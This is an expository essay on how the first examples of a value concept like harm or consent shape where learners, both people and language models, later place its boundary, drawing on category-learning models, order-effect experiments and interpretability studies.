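# How the first examples of a value concept shape where its boundaries later fall

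## What a concept's boundary is, and what "first example" can mean

A value concept, such as harm or consent, is one whose application carries a moral judgement. People and AI systems often learn one from a few labelled cases and must then judge new cases. Suppose a man tells his friend that the friend's car has been towed, lets him panic for five minutes and then admits it was a prank. One learner, whose first examples of harm were a broken arm and a bad burn, does not count the prank as harm. Another learner does count it, having started with a public insult and a night of worry over a false message. They have the same facts about the prank and disagree only because they compare it with different examples.

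Seed examples, which some writers call anchor examples, are the cases a teacher chooses to start with. A concept's boundary is the set of cases where a learner switches from applying the concept to not applying it. Psychologists have built precise models of how examples produce boundaries, but they have tested them mostly on artificial categories such as dot patterns, schematic faces and nonsense words, so applying them to harm or consent is an inference. The arithmetic below shows what each model implies, but not which model a given learner follows.

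### Prototypes, exemplars and rules

On the prototype account, a learner summarizes a category's examples as a typical member and compares each new case with that summary. Posner and Keele argued in 1968 that people abstract such a summary from experience. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, found that the members people rate as most typical tend to share the most attributes with other members. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, reviewed the main evidence for the prototype account: people trained on distorted versions of a pattern classify the original, which they have never seen, almost as quickly and accurately as the versions they trained on.

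Devraj, Griffiths and Zhang (2024), in *Reconciling categorization and memory via environmental statistics*, write the account in three steps. The distance between a new case x and a prototype P is the sum of their differences on each feature j, weighted by the attention w(j) that the learner pays to that feature:

d(x, P) = Σ w(j) · |x(j) − P(j)|

Similarity then falls off exponentially with distance, at a rate set by a sensitivity parameter c:

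s(x, P) = exp(−c · d(x, P))

With H for the harm prototype and N for the non-harm prototype, the probability that the learner answers "harm" is the share of similarity that belongs to H:

Pr(harm | x) = s(x, H) / [s(x, H) + s(x, N)]

The boundary lies where this probability is one half, which is where x is equally far from H and N. Sensitivity affects how abruptly the answers change on either side of the boundary, but not where it lies. Some philosophers similarly picture moral principles as regions around clear cases.

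Medin and Schaffer thought the summary unnecessary. On their exemplar account the learner keeps the individual cases, and a new case calls up the ones that resemble it. The formula is the same except that similarities to every remembered harm h and every remembered non-harm n replace the similarities to two prototypes:

Pr(harm | x) = Σ s(x, h) / [Σ s(x, h) + Σ s(x, n)]

Because the exponential of a sum is a product, similarity multiplies across features, so one large difference can make two cases dissimilar however many other features match. Medin and Schaffer give the example of a mannequin, which resembles a person in many ways but which nobody takes for one. In much the same way, a signature given at gunpoint resembles consent but isn't consent. Multiplication also gives a close match and a distant match a higher total similarity than two middling matches. If each mismatching feature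 multiplies similarity by 0.5, then a remembered case that differs in one feature and another that differs in three contribute 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625, while two cases that each differ in two features contribute only 0.5.

The prototype and exemplar accounts use the same curve and the same examples but give different results. *How do we generalize?* (2021) explains that this is because similarity is not a straight-line function of distance, so a new case's similarity to the average of the examples is not the same as the average of its similarities to each example. Suppose a learner with c = 1 has seen harms of severity 4 and 9 and now meets another case at 4. The prototype is 6.5, and the new case's similarity to it is exp(−2.5), about 0.08. Its average similarity to the two remembered cases is about 0.50, because one of them is identical to it.

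Zubek and Kuncheva (2018), in *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology*, treat the exemplar and prototype accounts as versions of one technique that differ in how many reference points represent a category. A single point, however, leaves out how much the category varies. Watermelons vary in size far more than basketballs do, so a sphere halfway between the two typical sizes is probably a watermelon, but we couldn't tell this from the average sizes alone. Harm surely varies widely too, since it ranges from a hurtful remark to a killing.

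A rule works differently. It is a condition on a few features that decides membership regardless of overall similarity, for instance:

harm if and only if someone suffers a bodily injury

or, on a single scale, harm if and only if severity ≥ k. Seed examples matter here because they leave some rules open and exclude others. The broken arm and the burn fit "bodily injury", and they also fit "needs a doctor"; the prank meets neither condition. The insult and the night of worry rule both of those out and fit "distress that the person did not agree to", which covers the prank. Further examples that fit the learner's rule leave it where it is. A case that contradicts it can make the learner drop it for another rule, so that the boundary jumps.

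A rule learner and an exemplar learner give the same answer on most new cases, so telling them apart takes a carefully built test. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021) describes one with coloured shapes, which can easily be adapted to harm. A learner is told that a deliberate shove is harm, but that an accidental insult and an accidental shove are not. It is then asked about a deliberate insult. A rule learner has seen that a shove may or may not be harm, concludes that intention decides, and answers "harm". An exemplar learner is split, because the new case shares one feature with the deliberate shove and one with the accidental insult. The accidental shove does not help, because it has nothing in common with the new case.

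*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) ran a test of this design on small transformers (the kind of neural network behind current language models). The networks generalised entirely by rule from examples they had trained on, but entirely by similarity to exemplars when the same sort of information was in the prompt. Earlier training on sequences that required rules could overcome this reliance on similarity. The networks were trained on synthetic data, and large current models may not show such a clean split between the two. Still, the result means that a developer who moves the same seed examples from a prompt into a training set may get a different boundary.

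People also shift from prototypes to exemplars as they learn. Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, had students sort 14 nonsense words into two groups and fitted prototype and exemplar models to each student's answers at successive stages. For categories that contained exceptions, the prototype model's error over the first 168 trials was 0.49, against 0.54 for the exemplar model. Over the last 168 trials of a second, longer experiment, the prototype model's error was 0.65, against 0.30 for the exemplar model. Rules based on a single letter fitted far worse, with an average error of 1.70 in the first experiment. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) reproduces this shift with a computer model that misclassifies the exceptions early and classifies them correctly later. A surgeon's incision is this kind of exception for the concept of harm,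 because it looks like a wounding but belongs with the non-harms.

This shift doesn't always happen, though. Smith and Minda found that the exemplar model fit better from the beginning when categories were small and overlapped heavily. Devraj and colleagues repeated the word task with 60 people in each of two conditions. The exemplar model's advantage grew over time, as before, when every word kept recurring equally often, but it shrank when each word recurred less and less often, as words do in newspaper headlines. A teacher who shows a few seed examples of harm at the start and never returns to them is closer to the second condition, which suggests that the learner would rely on a summary. But a few seeds also make a small category, which suggests that the learner would rely on exemplars. Whoever chooses the seeds should therefore work out the consequences in both cases.

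### A worked example on a severity scale

Put every case on a single scale of severity from 0 to 10, and let the non-harm prototype sit at 1 throughout. The broken arm and the burn are at 8 and 9, so the first learner's harm prototype is their average, 8.5. The boundary is halfway between the prototypes:

(1 + 8.5) / 2 = 4.75

The insult is at 4 and the night of worry is at 5, so the other learner has a harm prototype of 4.5 and a boundary at (1 + 4.5) / 2 = 2.75. The prank, at 4, now falls on the harm side. With c = 1, the learner who saw severe harms has about an 18% probability of calling the prank harm, compared with about 92% for the learner who saw mild ones.

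Now both learners see eight more harms with an average severity of 6, and each gives all ten examples equal weight. The prototypes become (8 + 9 + 48) / 10 = 6.5 and (4 + 5 + 48) / 10 = 5.7. The boundaries move to 3.75 and 3.35, so the gap between them shrinks from 2 points to 0.4. Both learners now call the prank harm, but they still disagree about anything with a severity between 3.35 and 3.75.

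An exemplar learner's boundary starts in nearly the same place but can end up somewhere else. The table adds two such learners, assuming that all eight later harms are at exactly 6 and that each learner remembers equal numbers of harms and non-harms, with all the non-harms at 1.

| How the learner uses the examples | Seeds 8 and 9 | Seeds 4 and 5 | 8 and 9, then eight at 6 | 4 and 5, then eight at 6 |
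|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, equal weights | 4.75 | 2.75 | 3.75 | 3.35 |
| All exemplars, c = 1 | 4.69 | 2.69 | 3.60 | 3.20 |
| Nearest exemplar only | 4.50 | 2.50 | 3.50 | 2.50 |

The bottom row shows the limit of very high sensitivity, where only the closest remembered case counts (the nearest-neighbour classifier in machine learning). In this limit, the severe seeds stop affecting the boundary as soon as a harm at 6 arrives. The mild seed at 4 keeps the boundary at 2.5 no matter how many harms at 6 follow, because it is the harm closest to the non-harms. It would have had the same effect if it had come last.

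### How much weight a first example keeps

A learner need not store ten examples in order to average them. It can hold a running prototype m and move it a fraction a of the way towards each new example x:

m(t) = m(t−1) + a(x(t) − m(t−1))

If a = 1/t, the step shrinks as examples accumulate, and m(t) is the plain average of all the examples so far. After 50 examples, each one, including the first, has 2% of the weight.

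If a stays fixed at 0.1, each new example gets a tenth of the weight and leaves nine tenths for the earlier ones. After 50 examples, the one that started the average has a weight of 0.9^49, or about 0.6%, while the latest has 10%. This extra influence of the latest examples is called recency. Early on, the same rule produces primacy, the extra influence of the earliest examples. The starting example still has 39% of the weight after ten examples, and it stays above an equal share until the thirty-fifth arrives. In the severity example, a learner with a = 0.1 who sees the two seeds in ascending order and then eight harms at 6 ends with a boundary at 3.95 or 3.09. That gap is 0.86, compared with 0.4 under equal weighting, and it shrinks to about 0.01 after 50 examples.

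So neither version of the rule gives a first example a lasting advantage, though a temporary advantage can easily look lasting in a test that stops after ten examples. A lasting advantage needs another mechanism, such as the one in Hart's 1968 condensed nearest neighbour algorithm, which Zubek and Kuncheva describe. The algorithm stores a new example only if the examples already stored would misclassify it, and what it ends up storing depends on the order in which the examples arrive.

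If the algorithm is given a non-harm at 1 and then a harm at 6, it stores both and puts the boundary halfway between them, at 3.5. A harm at 4 that comes next is already on the correct side, so the algorithm never stores it. If the two harms come in the opposite order, the algorithm stores the 4, puts the boundary at 2.5 and never stores the 6. A case at 3 is then labeled a non-harm after the first order and a harm after the second. More passes through the examples won't change this, because neither version gets any of them wrong. A person who stops paying attention once their answers are right might behave in a similar way, and psychologists have proposed limited memory as another explanation of primacy in people.

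### Four senses of "first"

The two learners in the prank case saw different examples, while the learners in the paragraph before last saw the same examples in different orders. Writers use "first example" for both situations and for two more, and evidence about one often does not apply to another.

**"First" can mean earliest in a sequence.** The same examples in a different order then lead to a different boundary. This is an order effect in the strict sense, the only sense in which primacy and recency have a clear meaning. In an AI system, it can arise when a prompt lists labelled cases and the model learns from them without any change to its weights (in-context learning). It can also arise in fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, if the developer does not shuffle them. Human annotators can show the same effect when they learn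 a labelling guideline case by case.

"First example" can mean the example that comes earliest in a training pipeline. Developers train a language model in stages, each starting from the weights the previous one left. The largest of the six open models in the K2 Team's report *K2-Horizon* (2026) went through pretraining on 15.1 trillion tokens (word fragments), midtraining on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully curated text, reinforcement learning in five separate domains, and a final round of fine-tuning on demonstrations. The order after midtraining varies. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts fine-tuning on demonstrations before reinforcement learning, and adds that production systems usually go through the stages more than once. A developer can also add a stage specifically for values, as Anthropic has done with synthetic documents about its model spec, the written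 statement of how a model should behave.

An example's training stage is separate from its position within that stage. Because pretraining comes before the developer's examples, a pretrained language model is not a blank learner when it sees its first seed example of harm. *LECAT* (Mun, Sap and Elazar, 2026) tested what models had learned in pretraining about 199 pairs of a category and a feature, such as airplanes and fast, including some national and gender stereotypes. The models had trouble adjusting the feature to circumstances, such as an airplane having a broken engine, and bare repetition of the general statement in the training text was associated with less flexibility at every model size. In a small model trained from scratch on invented categories, repetition again reduced flexibility, while a mixture of instances, exceptions and qualifying contexts made learning more robust. In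 the updating rule, m therefore already has a value before the developer's first example, and the developer does not know how much weight that value has.

**The first examples may be the only ones given.** A developer who asks a model to flag harmful messages may put only two examples in the prompt, and a written policy may illustrate a principle with two cases. No later examples dilute them, so the boundaries in the severity example stay at 4.75 and 2.75. This effect comes from which examples were chosen, so reversing their order would not remove it. Because it doesn't require primacy, it is the easiest of the four to produce and the easiest to misreport as an order effect.

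**The examples from which more data are made.** Developers now generate much of their training text with other models; about 10 trillion tokens of the *K2-Horizon* pretraining data are synthetic. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, a project on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, started this process from a short bulleted list of traits. A set of labelled cases can also be the starting point, either as a pattern for new cases or as a guide for a model that labels existing ones.

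The eight later harms in the severity example brought the two learners' boundaries closer together because they weren't modeled on the seeds and averaged 6 for both learners. If a model had instead written eight harms similar to each learner's pair of seeds, they would have averaged around 8.5 for one learner and 4.5 for the other. The boundaries would have stayed at about 4.75 and 2.75, but each would have been based on ten examples instead of two.

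## Whether early examples last in people

An ideal learner would end with the same boundary whatever order the examples came in. The usual model of such a learner is Bayesian. It gives every hypothesis h about the concept a starting probability, called the prior, and multiplies it by the probability of each example e if h were true, called the likelihood. After rescaling so that the results add up to one, each hypothesis has a new probability, the posterior:

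P(h | e1, …, eT) ∝ P(h) · P(e1 | h) · P(e2 | h) · … · P(eT | h)

An ideal learner multiplies the probabilities of the examples under each hypothesis. The order of multiplication doesn't change the product, so an example counts the same whether it comes first or last. This holds as long as the probability of an example depends only on the hypothesis and not on earlier examples. If a teacher's standard drifts, or similar cases tend to arrive together, the order carries information that an ideal learner should use.

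### The same seven numbers in two orders

People depart from this ideal even in very simple tasks. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that Thaker, Tenenbaum and Gershman published in 2017. People saw members of an unknown category of numbers one at a time and predicted which other numbers from 1 to 100 belonged to it. One sequence was 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36, 39. The other was 30, 33, 24, 21, 36, 31, 39, which has the same numbers but moves 31 from second place to sixth.

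When 31 came second, people inferred something like "numbers around 30" and kept that idea even though every later number was a multiple of three. When 31 came sixth, they had already settled on multiples of three and ignored the exception.

A small calculation shows what an ideal learner would have done. Suppose there are only two hypotheses, "any number from 20 to 40" and "multiples of three from 20 to 40", and they start out equally probable. Suppose also that 1% of examples are mistakes, which could be any number from 1 to 100, and the rest are drawn at random from the category. Seven of the 21 numbers in the range are multiples of three, so each multiple of three favours the narrower hypothesis by about 3 to 1. The number 31 favours the wider one by about 472 to 1, because under the narrower hypothesis it could only be a mistake.

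| Numbers seen so far | Probability of "multiples of three" if 31 comes second | Probability of "multiples of three" if 31 comes sixth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 90% |
| 3 | 2% | 96% |
| 4 | 5% | 99% |
| 5 | 15% | 99.6% |
| 6 | 34% | 34% |
| 7 | 60% | 60% |

Other assumptions would change the final 60%, but equally in both columns. The ideal learner finishes undecided between two reasonable readings of the numbers, while people finished with whichever reading had looked better early on.

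### How a learner with few hypotheses gets stuck

The calculation was easy because it had two hypotheses. A real learner could think of any number of them and can't update them all. One way to cope is to keep a small sample of hypotheses and let it stand in for the whole posterior. Statisticians call this method sequential Monte Carlo, or a particle filter, and they call the hypotheses in the sample particles. In the version that Piriyakulkij and colleagues use, it works like this:

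1. After the first example, the learner generates a set of hypotheses that might explain it, say 70. Several of them may be the same.
2. When another example arrives, the learner revises some of the hypotheses in light of it.
3. The learner gives each hypothesis a weight according to how well it explains all the examples so far.
4. The learner draws a new set of 70 at random from the weighted ones. Hypotheses with high weights get copied several times, and those with low weights mostly disappear. The learner then returns to step 2 for the next example.

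Order matters because of the loss in step 4. In the sequence with 31 in second place, "multiples of three" has a probability of 0.63% after two numbers. If we ignore revision, the chance that none of 70 draws picks it is 0.9937^70, or about 64%. With only 20 particles, the chance is about 88%. Once the hypothesis is lost, the five multiples of three that follow can't raise its probability, because there is no copy left to reweight. In the other sequence, "any number from 20 to 40" has almost vanished before 31 appears, so the learner has to treat 31 as a mistake.

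The revision in step 2 lets the learner recover a lost hypothesis, but only if the learner happens to think of it again. In Piriyakulkij and colleagues' model, a large language model (GPT-4) generates new hypotheses from the examples and the current hypotheses. Each new hypothesis consists of a short English description and a small computer program that tests whether a number belongs. Shorter descriptions get a higher prior.

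If this account is right, anything that reduces the number of hypotheses a person can hold should make early ideas harder to give up. Thaker and colleagues tested this by having some people memorize three irrelevant numbers during the task. The distracted people anchored more strongly in the sequence where 31 came sixth, but distraction made almost no difference when 31 came second. Piriyakulkij and colleagues reproduced the pattern by cutting their model from 70 particles to 20. Their model also matched people's answers better than the one Thaker and colleagues had designed for the task, which needed 130 particles, or 70 to imitate distraction.

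The number of particles is a setting in a program, though, and nobody has counted the hypotheses a distracted person considers. The account is more credible because it also works on other tasks. Piriyakulkij and colleagues applied their model to 250 rules for transforming lists of numbers, which people had learned from a series of examples. With five new proposals per example, the model's accuracy across the rules was much closer to people's than that of an earlier program that searched through as many as 500,000. The match was worse when the model took in all the examples at once instead of one by one. In a game where players work out a hidden rule about coloured shapes, giving the model more computation made it more like people up to a point and then less like them. People seem to consider a few possibilities at a time, which is the condition under which early examples can have a lasting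 effect.

For a value concept, the equivalent of 31 would be a case that contradicts the learner's early idea. Someone who has concluded from a broken arm, a burn and a few bruises that "harm" means bodily injury might dismiss a public insult labelled "harm" as a labelling error. Someone who saw the insult second might never have adopted that rule. This can happen even if the early cases aren't vivid or well remembered, as long as they make one reading look much better than another before the deciding case arrives.

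### An early idea as a building block

In the number task, an early idea crowds out a rival. An early idea can also become part of later ideas, and then the same examples can help or hinder depending on which come first. Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2023), in *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, tested this in four experiments with 570 people.

Participants watched a "magic egg" roll into a stick and change the stick's length. The egg had some number of stripes and some number of spots, and the stick consisted of segments. The hidden rule was

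new length = stripes × old length − spots

so an egg with two stripes and one spot turned a stick of three segments into one of five. People saw three examples, wrote down their guess at the rule, and predicted the outcome for eight new pairs of egg and stick. They then saw three more examples, wrote a new guess to cover all six, and predicted the same eight outcomes again. Earlier examples stayed on the screen, so nobody had to remember them.

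One group first saw the three eggs that had stripes but no spots, which make the multiplication easy to notice, and then three eggs with both. Another group saw the same two batches in the opposite order. By the end, both groups had the same six examples in front of them. Across the first two experiments (the second swapped the roles of stripes and spots), people who started with stripes alone got 44.7% of the final predictions right, compared with 22.6% for people who started with the mixed eggs. Guessing would give about 6%. The difference was larger in what people wrote, with 37.8% of those who started with stripes stating the whole rule, compared with 6% of those who started with the mixed eggs.

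The written guesses also show where the second group went wrong. After seeing the three mixed eggs, 89% of the group had a complicated theory. One person proposed that the stick shrinks if there are more stripes than spots, stays the same if they are equal and grows if there are more spots. When they then saw the simple eggs, half of the people with complicated theories kept them or made them more elaborate. Only about a quarter of the group noticed that one feature multiplies the length, although 40% of the other group had worked this out from the same three simple eggs. Psychologists call this a garden path, after sentences whose opening words lead the reader to expect the wrong grammar.

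Of the people who discovered the multiplication at the start, 79% went on to find the full rule. Zhao and colleagues explain this with a model that saves useful partial rules and reuses each one as a single piece, so "stripes × old length" is as easy to build with as "stripes". A comparison model had the same basic operations but saved nothing. It tended to find the full rule after six examples in either order, much as the ideal learner would, so it could not reproduce the gap between the groups. The best-fitting model also sometimes went back through the examples in reverse, as people could do by scrolling up.

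These effects are large for a ten-minute task, but within each group some people got nearly everything right and others almost nothing, and the standardized difference in accuracy was a moderate 0.4. The gap was also smaller in the first experiment alone. *Powering up causal generalization* (Zhao, Bramley and Lucas, 2022) reports accuracy of 46.9% against 33.0% for those 165 people, though none of the participants who began with the mixed eggs stated the correct rule.

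The third and fourth experiments show a limit to the effect of order. In both, the batch with spots always used eggs with exactly one stripe. Multiplying by one changes nothing, so the six examples fitted "stripes × old length − spots" and "stripes × (old length − spots)" equally well. If people simply build on whatever they learn first, those who start with multiplication should prefer the first rule and those who start with subtraction should prefer the second.

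The results supported half of this prediction. Of the people who started with multiplication, 25.4% wrote the multiply-then-subtract rule, compared with 8.7% of those who started with subtraction. But only five of the 126 people who started with subtraction wrote the rule predicted for them. Zhao and colleagues think that people have a strong habit of adding or subtracting last when they combine ideas, and that this habit partly overrode the order of the examples. A learner's existing habits can therefore matter more than the examples they see first.

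Something similar could happen with consent. A learner who first sees cases that differ only in whether the person agreed might settle on "consent needs a yes", and later add "and the person must know what they are agreeing to". A learner whose first cases combine silence, pressure and deception might invent a more complicated theory and keep it. This is a guess by analogy, but work on categories with exceptions gives it some support. *Investigating interactions between types of order in categorization* cites two studies in which people learned better when the order of the examples followed a rule plus its exceptions.

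### When the latest example counts most

If people always gave extra weight to early examples, the effect should also appear when they estimate what a typical member of a category, or prototype, looks like. Most experiments infer a person's prototype from how they sort new cases. In *A New Method for Investigating Prototype Learning*, Busemeyer and Myung (1988) measured it directly by asking eight graduate students to draw it repeatedly as the examples came in.

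The students imagined that each pattern of four dots was a telescope photograph of four stars, distorted by the atmosphere. They saw five distorted photographs of each set of stars. After each one they drew where they thought the stars really were, then turned the page and could not look back. In every photograph, one star appeared 5 units to the left or right of centre. Each student saw all 32 possible sequences of left and right, so Busemeyer and Myung could work out how far each photograph had shifted the drawing.

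After one photograph, moving the star from left to right moved the drawing by 8.1 of the 10 units. The same change in the first photograph moved the final drawing by only 1.3 units, compared with 1.8 for the fourth photograph and 3.4 for the fifth. The best estimate is a plain average, in which each photograph would account for 2 units, so the fifth had much more influence than it should have and the first had less.

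After four or five photographs, the first also had slightly more influence than the second, a small primacy effect. Some students didn't show this effect, and it was much weaker than the influence of the latest photograph.

These results rule out both versions of the running prototype from the severity example. The latest photograph had less influence as photographs accumulated, but its influence would have stayed the same if people moved their prototype a fixed fraction of the way towards each new example. The results also showed recency, which an equal average would not produce. Busemeyer and Myung suggest a step that gets smaller over time, which could put people somewhere between the two versions. On the severity scale, such a learner's prototype of harm would start close to the seed examples, but the seeds would soon lose influence as other harms came in.

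Early examples persisted in the number and egg tasks but faded in the star task, and at least two differences between the tasks may explain why. In the number and egg tasks, people looked for a statement that explained all the examples, which they either kept or replaced when they saw a new one. In the star task, they estimated positions, which can shift a little each time. The egg task also kept every example in view, while the star task hid each photograph for good, and forgetting would favour recent ones. None of these experiments varied both factors with the same material, so it isn't clear how much each contributes. But the first difference fits the distinction between rules and prototypes, and it suggests that early examples should last longer when they point to a rule than when they only shift a sense of what is typical.

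Drawing after every photograph may have affected the results. Busemeyer and Myung point out that the students may have averaged in their own previous drawings, and that an earlier study found different order effects when people gave one estimate at the end. *How Do People Generalize Causal Relations over Objects?* reports a related effect in a task where people predicted several outcomes in a row without being told whether they were right. The order of the predictions changed what people concluded, although they received no new evidence. The paper's model treats a person's own earlier judgements as further examples. If that is right, the first few messages an annotator labels without feedback could also act as seed examples, even though no teacher chose their labels.

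### Recency that adapts to the sequence

The strength of the recency effect also varies. In *Learning Myopia*, Jones and Sieck had people diagnose imaginary patients with one of two invented diseases, based on three possible symptoms. After each diagnosis they learned the correct answer. In one condition, each patient had a 70% chance of having the same disease as the patient before. The chance was 30% in a second condition and 50% in a third, where the previous patient's disease didn't help predict the next.

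When each patient has a 70% chance of having the same disease as the previous one, it makes sense to take the previous patient into account. A runny nose together with swollen hands occurred in 17.8% of trebitis cases and 15.6% of philiosis cases, so these symptoms alone make trebitis about 53% likely. If the previous patient had trebitis, the probability rises to about 73%. If the previous patient had philiosis, it falls to about 33%. The order-free formula at the start doesn't apply here, because one example changes the probability of the next.

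People relied more on the previous patient when diseases tended to repeat, and the effect reversed when diseases tended to alternate. The leading models of category learning could not predict this. In some of them, the recency effect comes from how the model updates or how quickly its memories fade, and it stays the same whatever the sequence. The classic exemplar model of Medin and Schaffer has no recency effect, because it weights every remembered case equally, regardless of when it was seen.

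Jones and Sieck measured how one case influences the very next answer. That influence may disappear within a few cases and need not move the boundary permanently, but it can make the results of a test of order effects depend on how the examples are mixed. If someone teaches the concept of harm with ten harmful messages followed by ten harmless ones, the learner may notice that each label usually matches the one before it. A bias towards repeating the last answer could then look like a narrow concept of harm, or like a broad one if the harmful messages came last.

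### From artificial categories to moral ones

None of these experiments used a moral category. People learned about numbers, dots, invented diseases and magic eggs, and most of the tasks had a correct answer. Zhao and colleagues note that they tested abstract cause and effect, not subjective opinions such as political attitudes. Piriyakulkij and colleagues note that their model needs hypotheses that can be stated in clear English, and that even "chair" is hard to define this way; "harm" is unlikely to be easier.

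The difference could make early examples of a value concept last longer or fade sooner. When a task has a correct answer, a learner with the wrong rule keeps making predictions that fail. But a learner with a narrow idea of harm can dismiss a contrary label as the teacher's mistake, and there may be no further fact that settles the matter. On that view, early ideas about harm should be harder to change than early ideas about eggs.

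On the other hand, an adult learning a labelling guideline about harm or consent has already judged thousands of real cases and heard other people argue about them, whereas a magic egg is new to everyone. A teacher's first two examples may therefore do little more than show which of several familiar meanings the guideline uses. The examples could still matter a great deal if those meanings put the boundary in different places, as they do for the prank about the towed car.

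The experiments are also short. The number task had seven examples, the egg task had six and each set of stars had five photographs, which is about as many as a typical set of worked examples in a guideline. The results show that an early idea can survive a handful of contrary or clarifying cases within one sitting. The experiments did not test whether it would survive a month of labelling with regular corrections.

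## Whether early examples last in language models

A pretrained language model already has a concept of harm when a developer shows it the broken arm and the burn, unlike a young child or a neural network with random initial weights. It learned the concept from the many complaints, court reports, apologies and quarrels in its training text. The seed examples can select one of the meanings the model has learned, or shift where it starts to apply the word, but they don't create the concept.

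### What the model has before the first seed

As a language model processes a text, it turns each word or word fragment into a long list of numbers, its activations. Researchers look for concepts in these numbers as directions. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) uses the standard recipe, which is to average the activations over a set of harmful prompts, average them over a set of harmless ones, and subtract:

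v = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

A new prompt's harmfulness score is how far its activations lie along v. This is close to the prototype account, because the two averages act as prototypes and a cut-off halfway between them groups each prompt with the nearer average. The researchers' choice of prompts for computing v therefore works like a choice of seeds. A direction computed from death threats might score the towed-car prank differently from a direction computed from insults.

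Moral directions form early in training. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) compared moral with neutral texts in 25 successive versions of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. After only 1,000 training steps, the model's moral directions had a cosine of 0.869 with their final position in pretraining (1 means two directions coincide, and 0 means they are at right angles). By the end of pretraining, the cosine was 0.999. Fine-tuning on demonstrations then turned the directions by about 40 degrees, and they stayed there through the later stages of training.

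If all the activations turn together, every case keeps its place relative to the others, so that turn doesn't show whether fine-tuning moved the boundary of any moral concept. A simple classifier could pick out moral content perfectly in all 25 versions, but telling a moral story from a neutral one is much easier than deciding whether a prank counts as harm.

Larger models also separate kinds of moral concern before anyone fine-tunes them. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied seven base models (7 to 70 billion parameters) and their fine-tuned versions. They found separate directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. These directions also distinguished Reddit posts people had labelled with the same five concerns. The arrangement came from pretraining, and later training changed parts of it.

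The concerns are not independent, though. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that, in a model with a billion parameters, the directions for six moral concepts have an average cosine of 0.26 with each other, about 20 times the figure for matched non-moral concepts. That cosine corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees, so the concepts can still differ considerably. The overlap may also reflect emotional charge instead of morality, since moral statements tend to be emotional.

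Recognising harm is separate from acting on it. *HARC* (2026) distinguishes a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusing a request, and Reblitz-Richardson found that the refusal direction came largely from training after pretraining. In OLMo-3, the only model with a full causal test, refusal depended on a narrow signal of harm and depended little on the wider moral content the model used to judge right and wrong. A smaller check on a Llama model suggested that its refusals had a broader basis. So if two models fine-tuned on different seeds refuse different messages, they may still agree about which messages are harmful.

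### How examples in a prompt select a meaning

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, November 2026) gives the most detailed account so far of how a prompt's examples take effect. The study gave three base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters short sentences labelled with invented words, such as "bar" for complaints and "foo" for pleasant remarks. At the position of each label, the model stores the class of the sentence before it. When a new sentence arrives, about ninety attention heads (components that copy information from one position to another) compare its class with the stored ones and copy the labels whose classes match.

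This arrangement limits what examples can teach. The model never learned to label by a distinction, such as a rule about a word's third letter, if it did not already represent that distinction in an easily readable form, however many examples the prompt contained. When Gao and Gao inserted the missing class information by hand on one such task, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. They describe the link between representation and learning as correlational, but it fits the idea that seed examples select among distinctions a model already represents.

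The choice of example mattered very little as long as its class stayed the same. Gao and Gao measured this with the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats. Each additional nat multiplies the odds of the right label by about 2.7. Replacing an example with a sentence from the opposite class, while keeping the label, lowered the margin by 2.87 nats, cutting the odds of the right label by a factor of about 18. Replacing it with another sentence of the same class and length changed the margin by only 0.08 nats.

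On this account, it would make no difference whether the first example was the broken arm or the public insult if the model represented both simply as "someone got hurt". If it represented one as bodily injury and the other as distress, the two examples would lead to different answers about the prank. But Gao and Gao tested sentences that clearly belonged to one class or the other, and a borderline case might be more sensitive to the choice of first example.

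The label's own meaning matters too. Gao and Gao ran the same prompts with meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", and then with those labels swapped. In one 4-billion-parameter model the average margin was 5.40 nats with the natural labels and 0.35 with the swapped ones. Half the sum is the part that follows the examples, and half the difference is the part that follows the words:

(5.40 + 0.35) / 2 = 2.88 and (5.40 − 0.35) / 2 = 2.53

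The examples and the word's dictionary meaning had nearly equal influence. Further training as an assistant made both influences about two and a half times larger and left their ratio almost unchanged. In base models from the same family, the ratio of the dictionary meaning's influence to that of the examples fell from 1.03 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.73 at 8 billion, so the examples had relatively more influence in larger models.

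None of these labels was a moral word. But if "harm" behaves like "animal", a developer who writes it beside two seed examples also brings in everything the model associates with the word. With an invented label, the model's concept would depend more on the seed examples. That could help when a policy uses "harm" in an unusual sense, but it would lose useful associations when the developer wants the ordinary sense.

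### Order against selection

Suppose the seeds for a prompt are already chosen. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, measured how much their order still affects accuracy, using 15 models, among them GPT-5 Nano and open models of up to 27 billion parameters. For each task they drew 10 sets of examples, arranged each set in 10 orders, and scored every prompt on 500 test questions. Write a(i, j) for the accuracy with set i in order j. Their two measures are averages of standard deviations:

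order sensitivity = average over sets i of SD of a(i, 1), …, a(i, 10)

selection sensitivity = average over orders j of SD of a(1, j), …, a(10, j)

Rearranging the same examples changed accuracy by about two percentage points on average (a sensitivity of 0.0197), nearly as much as replacing them all (0.0225). Which examples were used mattered 9% more than their order when the model chose among fixed labels, and 46% more when it wrote out an answer. Smaller models tended to be more sensitive to both selection and order, but the ratio between the two sensitivities showed no clear trend with size. GPT-5 Nano was more sensitive to order than to selection.

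The selection figure probably includes some of the effect of order. To hold the order fixed, Li and colleagues sorted each set (by label, if there were labels, and then alphabetically) and applied the same shuffle to every set. But a shuffle that moves the fifth example to the front puts a different example first in each set. If no shuffle is better than another on average, subtracting the squares of the two figures leaves a spread of roughly 0.011 for the choice of examples alone.

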